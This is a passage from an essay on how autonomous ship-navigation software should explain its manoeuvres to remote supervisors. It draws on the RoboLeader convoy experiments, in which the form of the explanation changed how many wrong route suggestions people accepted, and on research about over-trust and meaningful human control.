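Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera images for threats and answering questions from their commander. When the map showed a possible danger ahead, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested another route. Six of its 18 suggestions over three missions were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information participants needed to recognise the wrong suggestions, such as news that the danger had already cleared.

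One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion, another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the third also saw how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the reasons were longer because they covered every hazard and the weight RoboLeader had given it. The table shows how many of the six wrong suggestions people accepted on average.

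| What RoboLeader gave | Hazards shown on the current route | Hazards shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, a short reason cut the number of errors by about two thirds, and adding the age of the information undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date or still accurate, and participants who couldn't tell deferred to RoboLeader. A ship's display could create the same problem by showing that a radar track is 40 seconds old without indicating whether that is too old to trust.

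The other large difference in the table is between people who knew nothing about the alternative route and people whose map showed its hazards. When given only the suggestion, the first group accepted 3.25 wrong suggestions and the second accepted 1.00. Once people could see both routes, reasons made little difference, and the rise to 1.50 when the age of the information was added could well be due to chance. The two experiments used different people, but the gap is large and suggests that a supervisor may gain more from seeing the traffic along the proposed track than from reading why the software chose it.

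Relying on the participants' opinions would have led to the wrong design. In the first experiment, the group that made the fewest errors rated RoboLeader lowest for trust and usability. The group that also saw the age of the information scored highest on noticing things in the surroundings, but made worse route decisions. Wright and colleagues suspect that this group had more time to look around because it was neglecting the route task.

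The experiments leave out time pressure. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they decided. A ship would travel further while its supervisor read the extra line, but the convoy didn't, so the results can't show how people would have coped if it had kept moving. Like Caskade and the Recommender, RoboLeader was wrong far more often than a ship's software should be.

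### Trust that the explanation hasn't earned

Giving a reason can make people trust a system more, even if the reason tells them nothing new. The National Academies cite several studies that found this, and warn that people may come to rely on the system too much. They explain part of the effect with Lee and See's 2004 model, in which people may trust a system because they find its reasoning sound or just because its manner is familiar. Software that talks like a pilot can therefore gain some of the trust people would give a pilot, regardless of what it says.

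Ship designers have good reason to translate the planner's scores into a navigator's language, but the resulting explanations can sound competent even when they are wrong. For example, the software can report "Complies with Rule 15" when it has misidentified the other vessel. Showing the vessel's classification next to the explanation would at least remind the supervisor what to check.

People are more likely to accept a proposal when it is framed positively, according to research by Tversky and Kahneman that the National Academies cite. An explanation that lists only the advantages of a turn always frames it positively, so it may make supervisors more likely to accept the turn.

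### Understanding without time or authority

Suppose two ships are meeting head-on and are one mile apart when the display shows one ship's supervisor that the software has misread the encounter. Only two minutes remain before the ships meet, and a large ship will take much of that time to respond to its helm. If the data link is also slow, the supervisor may understand exactly what is going wrong and be unable to prevent it.

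Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* quotes Gunhild Sætren, a professor who works on remote ship operation, as saying that meaningful human control "is not just a symbolic emergency button". In her view, it requires real authority, situation awareness, time and the ability to intervene. A display can show supervisors how much time they have left and which manoeuvres are still possible, but it can't give them the authority to carry them out.

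Employers have to make it possible for supervisors to act on the information they are given. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, argues that people's ability to act on what they find depends on their time, authority and resources, and on how the organisation holds people accountable. A shipping company that questions every override, or counts the extra fuel each one uses, will teach its supervisors to approve turns they doubt. More transparency could leave such a supervisor worse off, because after an accident the log would show that the warning was on the screen.

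### A simple crossing and a crowded strait

The maritime trials have not compared these ways of timing information, so a designer has to infer a scheme from the arithmetic and from experiments in other fields. For a supervisor with one ship in the crossing encounter, and for the same supervisor in a strait with a dozen vessels nearby, it might look like this:

| Information | Simple crossing | Crowded strait |
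|---|---|---|
| Detected vessels, sensor faults and control mode | Always visible | Always visible |
| Planned track and time left to change it | Always visible | Always visible |
| Encounter labels | On every vessel nearby | On vessels that affect the plan |
| Reason for the turn | One sentence when the encounter begins | A few words if the turn is unusual, otherwise on request |
| Comparison with another manoeuvre | On request | In a review after the passage |
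| How the software weighs its objectives | In training and after updates | In a briefing before the passage |

In the crossing, the supervisor has time to read a sentence. They should spend most of the remaining time watching the water the ship is turning into, where the fishing boats are.

In the strait, a comparison of two tracks may be out of date before the supervisor finishes reading it. The software should still briefly explain an unusual turn, because a supervisor who doesn't understand it may take over and steer into the vessel the turn was meant to avoid. The briefing should cover what the software is likely to do there, such as slowing down when it has no room to turn, so that the supervisor recognises the manoeuvre.

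A designer can also try to give the supervisor more time. If one of the ships in the head-on meeting slows from 15 knots to 10, the supervisor has just over seven minutes instead of six, although slowing isn't always safe with traffic close behind. The company can assign a supervisor to that ship alone until it is through the strait. If encounters still come faster than one person can judge them, the ship needs an officer on the bridge or a different route, because rearranging the screen won't solve the problem.
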